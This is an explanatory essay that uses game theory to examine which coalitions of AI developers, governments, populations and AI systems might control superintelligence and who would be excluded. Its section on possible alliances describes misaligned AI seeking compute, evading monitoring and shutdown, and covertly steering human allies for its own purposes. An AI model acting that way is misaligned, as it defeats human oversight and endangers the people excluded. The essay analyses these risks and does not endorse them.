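# Coalitions among AI developers, states and AI systems, and who shares in the gains of superintelligence

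## Who are the parties, and what would it mean to be excluded from the gains?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from science and engineering to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, with money from investors and encouragement from governments. Whoever controls it could become far richer and more powerful than everyone else. A coalition would probably control it, meaning a group of parties that act together and divide what they gain, whether or not they have a signed agreement. Who belongs to that coalition matters a great deal, as does whether its members would have any reason to share with people outside it.

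Researchers have not agreed on a technical test for superintelligence, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which quotes Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defining it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". The term also has an official meaning in the United States. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term covers exactly what the old one did, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises the underlying statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, and so would include a program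 that recommends films.

The most detailed outside evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds the productivity figures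 implausible. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times.

Forecasters draw different conclusions from the same evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI system that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of even the automated researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang says that superintelligence "is arriving". Tadepalli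 thinks superintelligence is unlikely in 2027, partly because METR studied only the automation of AI research, and skill at that may not carry over to fields where data are hard to collect.

### The parties and what they want

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their day, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They want to stay at the front, and their investors want a return. Several also say they want to go slower. In a statement of November 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it asked for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It also said it wanted many companies to succeed and no sole winner. (A company that isn't sure of winning has its own reasons to prefer that.)

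Anthropic faces the same conflicting pressures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said material was redacted from METR's report because it was commercially sensitive and because it might show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered.

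Home governments are those of the states where frontier developers are based, above all the United States and China. They want military strength, economic growth and an advantage over each other. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new body whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, which suggests that his administration considers the stakes high. But a government rarely has a single set of interests. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry.

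Chip and energy suppliers, which developers can't do without, want large orders and, ideally, many competing buyers. A slowdown threatens those orders, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for one. Governments restrain these suppliers but also court them. Members of Congress are pushing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. When Huang resigned in November over a scandal, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated him 11 days later. Local opposition to data centres is a further difficulty for power companies. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

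Middle powers, such as Japan and Germany, are economically or technically important states that do not host the leading frontier developers. They want access to the best models, some of the income, and protection against states with more advanced AI. To prevent an extreme concentration of power, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across borders. This would also leave middle powers something to bargain with.

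AI systems count as a party only if they pursue goals of their own. Developers try to make systems do what people intend, and a misaligned system is one that has ended up with different goals. Such a system might seek more computing power or try to avoid monitoring and shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. According to Outlook India's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a risk from future systems and says current ones lack the necessary capabilities.

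The remaining party is the general population, which is nearly everyone alive. People want an income, safety and some say over how they live, and the main thing most of them can offer is their work. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, said in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025 that a ruler can lock a worker up but can't confiscate her ability to work. Running a giant company or invading a country has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. People also pay taxes and vote. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of US voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

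These groups overlap. A teacher whose pension fund holds Nvidia shares is a small investor, and a minister in a middle power is also a citizen whose job AI might one day do.

### Three people and a crate

A small example shows how parties like these bargain. A shopkeeper will pay 90 dollars to have a heavy crate carried upstairs. Ana, Ben and Carla are all willing to carry it. One person can't lift it, any two can, and a third adds nothing.

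Ana and Ben agree to do it for 45 dollars each, which leaves Carla with nothing. So Carla offers Ben 60 to lift it with her and keeps 30 for herself, and both of them gain. Now Ana has nothing, but she can win Carla over by offering her 45. That leaves Ben out, and he starts bidding again. An equal split of 30 dollars each isn't stable either, because any two of them could drop the third and take 45 each. In fact no division is stable, because however they share the 90 dollars, some pair gets 60 or less between them and could get 90 without the third.

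Any two of the parties here form a winning coalition, meaning that together they can impose their decisions on everyone outside it. Game theorists have formally modeled this kind of bidding, including cases where the players differ in strength, as governments and companies do.

An outside option is what a party gets if it walks away from an agreement. In the example it is zero for everyone. If a café offers Ana 50 dollars for the same hour, she will turn down any share smaller than that. The offer protects her from a bad bargain, but it also makes her more expensive to include, so Ben and Carla may lift the crate without her.

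Leverage is the ability to make others worse off, or to deny them a benefit, by withholding something they need. Ana has little leverage over Ben while Carla is available, because Ben can replace Ana with Carla. If Carla goes home and Ana refuses to help, Ben loses the whole job. If Ben gets a trolley that lets him move the crate alone, both women lose their leverage. He might still give them some of the money, but only because he wanted to.

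Suppose, finally, that Ben can't afford the trolley and asks Ana to help pay for it in return for half of everything he earns with it. He may be sincere, but once he has the trolley he no longer needs her. Unless a court or somebody stronger will enforce the promise, she has only his goodwill. This is a commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Ana can foresee this and may refuse to pay. If she does, Ben can't buy the trolley and they both lose a deal they wanted.

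Superintelligence could allow the party that comes out ahead to do without the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion, their term for a period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI. Until then, each party still needs the others and doesn't know who will come out ahead.

### Income, political power and survival

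"Exclusion" can mean the loss of three things, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", complaining that when people say humanity might lose control, some mean human extinction and others mean something much milder.

Exclusion from income means losing one's share of what the economy earns. A translator is excluded in this sense if her clients have all switched to AI, she owns no shares, and her country has no programme to support her. The firms that replaced her may be making record profits. She can still vote and, with her family's help, eat.

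Exclusion from political power means losing any real influence over collective decisions. Hadshar's example is a future United States that still holds elections. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that big technology companies have biased in the companies' favour. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and voters go along because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public believes. Qureshi objected that people would surely be outraged to lose rights their predecessors spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed that the United States was unlikely to abolish the vote, but she worries that elections could continue without deciding anything important.

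People excluded from the means of survival lose food, water, shelter, energy or physical safety. In a hypothetical dry farming region, the owners of data centres and automated factories might outbid poor residents for water, electricity and land, with no authority stepping in. This could happen without anyone intending harm, because the machines are profitable enough for their owners to pay more than the residents can.

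The three don't always occur together. Hadshar's voters are well fed and powerless. Citizens of Qatar are already in a milder version of that position, since they receive generous public services, partly funded by gas exports, but can't vote their ruler out. Conversely, people who have lost their wages but kept an effective vote could tax the owners of AI and pay themselves an income, as long as officials carry out what the voters decide.

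Still, the three are connected over time, and political power seems to protect the other two. People who are comfortable but have no leverage are in the same position as Ana and Carla after Ben gets the trolley. They live on what someone else chooses to give them, and that person or a successor can later choose differently. Hadshar describes most people in such a world as living on state handouts at the whim of an elite.

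These are all arguments about the future. Hadshar offers her story as an illustration, and if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would expect only the moderate concentrations of power that history has already seen. The outcomes she describes range from a handful of people making every political decision that matters to a fairly broad set of organisations making those decisions while elections count for little.

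### Who might ally against whom

A coalition that excluded most people could take three forms. In one, some humans ally against other humans, using AI as a tool. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this human takeover, "by whoever controls superintelligence". In one of Hadshar's versions, the head of an AI company secretly builds loyalty to himself into models that the government then adopts. Obedient AI systems are not members of this coalition, however capable they are.

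In another, AI systems with goals of their own ally against humans in general. This is what most writers mean by AI takeover, and some think it could happen soon. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

The remaining form is an alliance between AI systems and some humans. A system might offer a general or a company the means to seize power, and ask in return for computing power and protection from being shut down. Each side would then face Ana's problem of not knowing what the other would do once it no longer needed help. The humans might not know that they were in such an alliance. A general could believe that his AI systems simply obey him when they are steering him for their own purposes, and outside observers might not be able to tell the difference either.

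The different forms of exclusion call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, if developers learn to make AI reliably obedient, they remove much of the danger that AI systems will turn against people, but they also give whoever controls those systems a workforce that never refuses an order.

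## How does a winning coalition form, and whom does it leave out?

The bidding over the crate never settles, because some pair can always do better by dropping the third person. Other bargains do settle, and game theorists have studied since the 1940s when that happens and who is left out. Their models differ mostly in what the winners can do to one another afterwards.

### What each group could get on its own

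Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, starts by assigning every possible coalition S a number, v(S), which is the amount its members can win for certain, whatever everyone else does. A single number is enough only if members can pay one another in something like money, and if outsiders could carry out their worst threats without much harm to themselves. A government that could stop a rival's AI project only by starting a war doesn't meet the second condition, so v(S) would understate what the rival can count on.

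One of his examples is a trade in gloves. Rita and Raj each own a right glove, and Lena owns the only left glove. A matching pair sells for 6 dollars, and a single glove is worthless. (Shapley priced a pair at 1 dollar, but a price of 6 makes the shares whole numbers.) Nobody can earn anything alone, and Rita and Raj can't earn anything together. Lena and either one of them can earn 6 dollars between them, and all three together can still earn only 6.

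The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by walking away. Lena and Raj must get at least 6 dollars between them, since otherwise they would leave and sell a pair by themselves, so nothing is left for Rita. By the same argument, Lena and Rita must get at least 6 dollars, so nothing is left for Raj. The core therefore contains only the division in which Lena takes all 6 dollars. In the crate example the core is empty. Each of the three pairs could earn 90 dollars on its own, so the three shares would have to add up to at least 135, but the shopkeeper pays only 90.

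The Shapley value is a different way to divide the money. Imagine that the players arrive in random order and each receives whatever his or her arrival adds to the total. There are six possible orders. Lena adds 6 dollars in the four orders where she doesn't come first, so on average she gets 4. Rita adds 6 dollars only if Lena is already there and Raj isn't, which happens in one order out of six, so she gets 1 dollar, and so does Raj. With n players, the general formula for player i is

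φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of its members. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, list the conditions that single out this formula. It divides the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike, and adds up when two games are combined into one. It also gives a player who adds nothing to any coalition exactly nothing, however badly she needs the money.

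Rita and Raj get something under the Shapley value and nothing in the core because the Shapley value reflects what they could do by combining. If they bargain as one party, Lena needs them as much as they need her, and an even split between the two sides gives Rita and Raj 1.50 dollars each. But Lena can offer Rita 2 dollars to make a separate deal, and Rita has no reason to refuse unless she and Raj can hold each other to their agreement to bargain together.

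Shapley applied the same calculation to a landlord and peasants who own no land. Suppose there are two peasants, and one working alone can grow a crop worth 60 dollars, while both together can grow 90 dollars' worth. The landlord adds 0, 60 or 90 dollars depending on whether he arrives first, second or third, so he gets the average, 50 dollars, and the peasants get 20 each. Now suppose that better tools let one peasant grow 84 dollars' worth, while two still grow 90. The landlord's share rises to 58 dollars and each peasant's falls to 16, even though the peasants work as well as before. If the field needed no workers, the peasants would add nothing to any coalition and would get nothing.

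### The smallest group that can win

Neither the core nor the Shapley value identifies which coalition will form. William Riker, an American political scientist, argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that people build a coalition just large enough to win. He called this the size principle. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, his conditions are that the game is zero-sum (whatever some players gain, others lose), members can make side payments to one another, and everyone is rational and has perfect information.

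Suppose five villages vote by simple majority on how to divide 60 dollars of tax money. Three villages can form a coalition and take 20 dollars each. If they let in a fourth, each gets 15, and if all five share, each gets 12. Once three villages have formed a coalition, they have no reason to admit anyone else. Outside these ideal conditions, Riker expected people to form coalitions as large as they believe will ensure a win, so an organiser who is unsure of her allies may recruit an extra one.

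Mathematicians and economists received Riker's book coolly. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, found a letter in which Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, advised Princeton University Press against publishing it. Morgenstern called even its outline of game theory "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Martin Shubik, who reviewed the manuscript for Yale, recommended publication but objected to Riker's heavy reliance on zero-sum games. He thought much of the analysis would still hold where interests conflict strongly but gains and losses don't cancel out.

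The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Hollow Victory* (1976) that Riker had proved his principle only for a very restricted class of games, and that recorded votes in the US House of Representatives overwhelmingly violate it. Shepsle, in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, had defended Riker against an earlier critic, Robert Butterworth, whose analysis he thought left out something important. Shepsle thought the claims one can make about coalitions depend on which theory of stable outcomes one applies to the game.

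Riker's assumption of a zero-sum game may not fit superintelligence, because the gains might be large enough for a coalition to give outsiders a comfortable income at little cost to its members. Control is harder to share, since each additional party with a veto over what the most capable systems do limits the others' freedom. Riker's reasoning therefore applies more strongly to political power than to income.

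Insiders can also want a small group when there is no vote to win. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a ruler who tells party members which of two investments will succeed, while everyone else has to guess. Those who choose correctly share a fixed surplus equal to 1 per citizen. If 10% of citizens belong to the party, a member can expect about 1.82 and an outsider 0.91. At 30%, the figures fall to about 1.54 and 0.77. Everyone therefore wants to join, but members want the party to stay small. The ruler may prefer a larger party, because he takes a cut of its total wealth, which grows with membership.

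### Coalitions whose members fear the next purge

In Riker's model, the winners divide the prize and the game ends. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008), examines what happens if the winners can then turn on one another. Each player in the model has a known amount of power, which might come from guns, money or votes. A subgroup can impose its will on the larger group if it holds more than a fraction α of that group's total power, where α is at least one half and less than 1. Players cannot make binding promises, and an expelled player never returns.

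Everyone prefers being in the final ruling coalition to being outside it. Insiders divide the gains in proportion to power, so each of them wants the coalition's total power to be as small as possible. Acemoglu and colleagues then lay down four axioms for the ruling coalition:

- Inclusion: every starting group has a ruling coalition, and all of its members come from that group.
- Power: the ruling coalition holds more than the fraction α of the starting group's power.
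- Self-enforcement: if the ruling coalition were the starting group, it would stay whole.
- Rationality: among the coalitions that satisfy the power and self-enforcement conditions, the one with the least total power rules.

The rationality axiom follows from what the players want. Suppose two coalitions both meet the conditions and one has less total power. All the members of the weaker coalition would choose it, since those who belong to both get a larger share in the weaker one, and the rest would be left out of the stronger one. Together they also have enough power to enforce that choice.

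These axioms lead to a recursive definition, in which the ruling coalition of a large group depends on those of the smaller groups inside it. Let Φ(X) be the ruling coalition that emerges from a starting group X. If X is a single person, that person rules alone, so Φ(X) = X. For a larger X, the candidates are the smaller groups Y inside it that have more than the fraction α of X's power and for which Φ(Y) = Y. If there are no candidates, X stays whole and is self-enforcing, so Φ(X) = X. Otherwise, Φ(X) is the candidate with the least total power. Ties can produce more than one ruling coalition, and the examples below leave them aside.

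Under simple majority rule, where α is one half, a coalition of two players with unequal power is never self-enforcing, because the stronger has more than half of the total and expels the weaker. A coalition of three players with power 3, 4 and 5 can last. None of them has more than half of the total of 12. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be expelled next. The player with 3 therefore refuses to join the player with 4 against the player with 5, and the same reasoning rules out the other two pairs, so all three stay. Riker's principle would have predicted a coalition of 3 and 4, the winning pair with the least total power.

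If a fourth player with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22 and winning takes more than 11, so the newcomer can't rule alone. He could win with any one or two of the others, but he would hold more than half the power in each of those coalitions and could then expel his partners. Even alongside 4 and 5, he has 10 out of 19. The players with 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them, which is enough to win, and they already form a self-enforcing coalition, so they expel the strongest player. He would be willing to offer them better terms, but his partners couldn't hold him to those terms once the players outside the coalition were gone.

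Acemoglu and colleagues also model the bargaining itself, with players who propose coalitions and vote on them in turn, and they find the same ruling coalition. They find that when players have nearly equal power and a simple majority decides, self-enforcing coalitions have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on, roughly doubling each time. A coalition of four is unstable because three members can expel the fourth without then splitting themselves. A coalition of seven is stable because any smaller majority within it would have four, five or six members and would itself split. An alliance of three equally strong AI companies could therefore become less stable by admitting a fourth.

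The historical evidence supports a model this precise only loosely, because no one can measure the power of each person in a ruling circle. But the record of dictators fits Egorov, Sonin and Acemoglu's general picture of danger from insiders. Egorov and Sonin cite political scientist Milan Svolik's count that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. They also cite research on regimes where several factions share power because none can defeat the others, an arrangement that at least resembles the standoff among 3, 4 and 5.

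### Adding the population

The next calculation is an illustration that doesn't appear in the 2008 paper. Suppose the players with power 3, 4 and 5 are two AI companies and a government, and everyone else acts together as a fourth player with power w. That power might come from work, taxes, votes or the ability to resist. A coalition still wins if it has more than half of the total power.

| Power of the population (w) | Who rules | Reason |
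|---|---|---|
| Above 12 | The population alone | It has more than half of all power |
| Between 5 and 12 | 3, 4 and 5 | They can win together, and no safe coalition has less power |
| Between 1 and 5 | 3, 4 and the population | Their total, 7 + w, is below the 12 that 3, 4 and 5 have |
| Below 1 | 3, 4 and 5 | The population is too weak to protect anyone |

When w is 10, the population takes the place of the strongest player in the paper's example, and the other three players expel it. If w falls to 2, the players with 3 and 4 take the population in as a junior partner and expel the player with 5. The new coalition has a total power of 9. No member has a majority, and any two who expelled the third would soon lose the weaker of the pair. The population holds 2 of the original 14 units of power, about 14%, but gets two ninths of the gains, about 22%.

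If the population's power is only 0.5, the partnership no longer works. The player with 4 would have more power than the player with 3 and the population combined, and could expel them both. The player with 3 foresees this and returns to the coalition with 4 and 5, which ignores the population.

The population's share therefore doesn't fall steadily as it loses power. It loses everything as w drops below 12, recovers a share below 5, and loses that share below 1. The share it gets when w is between 1 and 5 is little reassurance, because it depends on the three power holders fearing one another. If they merged into one player with power 12, that player would expel the population at any w below 12. The calculation also treats billions of people as one player who can bargain and keep track of threats. Real populations are divided, and a government might well include part of the public and exclude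 the rest.

The share of power needed to win also affects who is left out. Suppose w is 7 and winning takes more than two thirds of all power instead of half. The total is 19, so a coalition needs more than 12.67, and the players with 3, 4 and 5 fall just short with 12. The population could join any two of them to expel the third, but the same rule would then let a pair within that coalition expel another member, so all four stay.

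But with only the original three players, the two-thirds rule leaves the weakest worse off. The players with 4 and 5 together have 9 of the 12 units, enough to expel the player with 3. Neither can then expel the other, because 5 is less than two thirds of 9. A stricter threshold can make a small alliance safe for its members, who then have no reason to keep anyone else.

### Paying a few supporters or many

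Rulers also depend on people who don't share power with them as equals. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, which they developed at length in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, a group of size S. W is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and W is a large part of it. In a dictatorship, the selectorate might be the members of a ruling party, and W a few dozen generals and officials.

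A leader can spend money on public goods, such as the rule of law and national defence, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to her supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors imagine a budget of 1,000 dollars, which could buy a public good worth 20 dollars to each person in the country. A leader who needs 10 supporters can pay them 100 dollars each, which they prefer to the public good. A leader who needs 100 supporters can pay them only 10 dollars each, so they prefer the public good. With 50 supporters, each would get 20 dollars either way. Everyone outside the winning coalition also benefits from the public good, although the leader chose it to keep her supporters.

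The size of the selectorate affects how much of the budget a leader can keep. A challenger can promise the leader's supporters anything, but once in office he may choose different people. In the model, a supporter who helps him take power has only a W/S chance of a place in his lasting coalition, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate.

A simplified version with cash payments and no public goods shows how much a large selectorate is worth to the leader. Suppose she has 1,000 dollars a year and needs 10 supporters, and people value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A challenger can offer each supporter up to 100 dollars for the first year. If the selectorate has 100 members, a defector has only a one in ten chance of being paid in later years, so the leader can keep her supporters loyal for about 11 dollars each a year and have about 890 dollars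 left. With a selectorate of 20, she must pay about 18 dollars each. If the selectorate consists of only those 10 people, no one can replace them and she has to pay each the full 100.

A leader does best when she needs few supporters and could choose them from many people. This argument depends on supporters trusting the challenger less than they trust her. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) reworks the model around this comparison and finds that the leader can concede less to her supporters when their uncertainty is mostly about whom the challenger would favour.

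There is reasonable evidence that dictators buy support. In one study that Egorov and Sonin describe, Soviet archives on the allocation of cars to mid-level officials strongly suggest that the state used them to buy loyalty. Another study covers all dictatorships from 1946 to 1996 and finds that rulers who face a threat of rebellion make larger policy concessions and share more income. So a population seems to get more when it might rebel, which is hard to reconcile with the illustration above, where the other three expel a population with moderately high power. But in practice rulers often can't expel a whole population, and they need its work.

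It is harder to isolate the effect of coalition size itself. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone made the main empirical criticism in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008). The 2003 book estimates W from ratings of how countries choose their leaders, so democracies score high almost automatically. Better public services in high-W countries could therefore be the result of a free press or independent courts. To allow for this, the book controls only for the part of democracy that its measures of W and S can't explain. Clarke and Stone pointed out that this procedure credits W with everything it has in common with democracy. In a reply the same year, Morrow and his co-authors accepted the objection to the method, but they ran new tests and maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide.

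The dispute matters for predictions about AI. If AI systems took over the work of officials and soldiers, the size of the winning coalition (W) could fall while elections and newspapers carried on. Selectorate theory implies that public goods would then decline. If public goods have depended mostly on a free press, they might hold up for longer.

### Which assumptions AI might change

The model of Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that all players know each other's power. Outsiders already struggle to judge how capable an AI developer's internal systems are, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show. Small mistakes can matter a great deal. In the illustration, the player with power 5 is safe if the population's power is 5.5 but loses his place if it is 4.5. If he believes the higher number and his rivals believe the lower one, he will reject a compromise he ought to accept, and they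 may try to expel him.

Power also stays constant in the model, but AI could change it within a few years. A population with power 13 rules today. If everyone expects automation to reduce its power to 8, its rivals can wait, and the population has to use its majority before losing it.

The players can't make binding promises either. If they could, the player with 10 might agree to give up his ability to expel the others, and they might let him stay. Rulers sometimes gain by limiting themselves. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which lieutenants support a leader only if he accepts constitutional limits, because otherwise they can't trust him to reward them later. They also describe a ruling party whose members find out when its leaders seize another member's property, which gives them a reason to protect one another.

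*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) goes to the other extreme and assumes that agreements always bind. Once a coalition has signed, it acts as a single player and never reopens the division of its gains. The paper acknowledges that letting members renegotiate would probably change its results on whether everyone eventually joins. AI might make agreements more binding, for example if systems could check one another's intentions. It could also make existing promises less reliable by giving one party enough power to ignore the courts.

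Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues assume for convenience in their 2008 model that expulsion is permanent, but real exiles plot to return and publics revolt. Egorov and Sonin regard violent comebacks as an important feature of dictatorships that standard models of changing power can't represent. The chance of a comeback gives rulers a reason to treat outsiders with some care, or to kill them. AI surveillance and automated weapons could make the assumption of permanence realistic by making a return nearly impossible. But a capable AI system might also make it easier for a small group of exiles to return than ever before.

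## What can each party withhold from the others?

The models above represent each player's power as a single number. In practice, power comes from controlling particular things that other parties need, such as chips or votes. A holder can cut some of these off within hours, while withholding others takes years to have an effect. Withholding something also harms the holder, and better AI will strengthen some kinds of leverage and weaken others.

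### Models, chips and electricity

A frontier developer usually runs its models on computers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore cut off a customer at once, and the customer can't prepare by stockpiling answers to questions that haven't come up yet. But a developer that does this loses revenue and trust, and its customers will look for a rival model that is nearly as good. As AI improves, control over access gives the developer more leverage if the gap between the leading model and its substitutes widens, or if customers have built their businesses around that model. It gives much less leverage where good models are free to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

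A supplier can also apply pressure without cutting off supply completely. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* predicts that a country that dominates AI economically would prefer subtler limits on supply, much as big oil producers have. A customer country might notice only that its companies wait longer for new models than their American competitors do.

A few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The US government can block many sales by all three companies because it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology.

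Stopping chip sales works more slowly than stopping model access, because chips already in use keep running for years. It also costs the seller money and gives the buyer a reason to find substitutes. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers (Bennett School, Cambridge, 2026). The US has wavered over the same trade-off. In April 2025 it required licences for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but it reversed course three months later. Better AI makes each chip more valuable, so the leverage from withholding chips should grow for now, though AI might eventually help excluded countries make their own chips.

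The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an early 2026 essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In 2024 the two countries released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. The capacity figure counts computers by where they are, not by who controls them. If an American company owns a data centre in the Gulf, the host government can cut its electricity, but the company can lock out users and the US government can give the company orders.

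Host governments, grid operators and sometimes local residents have leverage over AI developers through data centres and energy. They can disconnect a site in minutes or refuse permission for a new one, though a refusal hurts the developer only gradually, over the years the site would have taken to build. Either way they lose investment and tax revenue, and the developer may build elsewhere next time. Their leverage grows with AI's demand for electricity, at least until companies have spread their sites across many countries. Enemies can also attack data centres. Iranian drones have hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which Tech Policy Press describes as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

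### Money, coercion and people

Investors can refuse to pay for a developer's next expansion, but they can't easily take back what they have already put in. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, a record for a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Shareholders who dislike its decisions can now sell, which lowers the share price, but the company keeps the money it raised. An investor who refuses to fund an expansion also gives up a possible profit, and another investor may step in. Investors have strong leverage while each generation of models costs more than the last, but it weakens once developers can pay for expansion out of revenue.

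Governments can fine companies, ban their products, seize property and arrest people, and an order can take effect the same day. But heavy use of these powers makes investors nervous, and courts can undo it. Force against another state invites retaliation. Better AI could give governments more capable weapons and surveillance, but a government whose army runs on one company's models has to be careful how it treats that company.

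Skilled staff can resign, and a developer that loses its best researchers may take months to recover. But a researcher who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps a large holding of shares, and achieves little unless many colleagues leave too. For now, AI seems to be making skilled staff more productive, so a developer loses more when one of them leaves. If AI learns to do their whole job, they will have little left to withhold.

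Large customers can refuse to buy. A ministry can cancel a contract in a day, while a law closing a whole market may take years. Either way, the buyer gives up tools that its competitors keep. Developers care about foreign markets when they need revenue and have computing power to spare. A developer with more customers than it can serve loses little by leaving one country. If it could use superintelligence to make products itself, it might not need to sell access at all.

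Most people can withhold only their work and their votes. A strike can close a port within a day, but strikers lose wages and have to act together. They also lose leverage as AI takes over their work. Voting requires almost no sacrifice, and votes needn't lose their force as AI improves, but elections happen only every few years.

### The government shuts down Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to selected users. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for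 Frontier AI*). This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The crisis began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which rival models could also find. It warned that the same standard would halt new models across the industry. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the facts murky.

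The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This time it cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

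Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using the model involves an export at all. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. But the same rules don't treat sharing compiled software as a release, even though an engineer with enough time can work out the source code from it.

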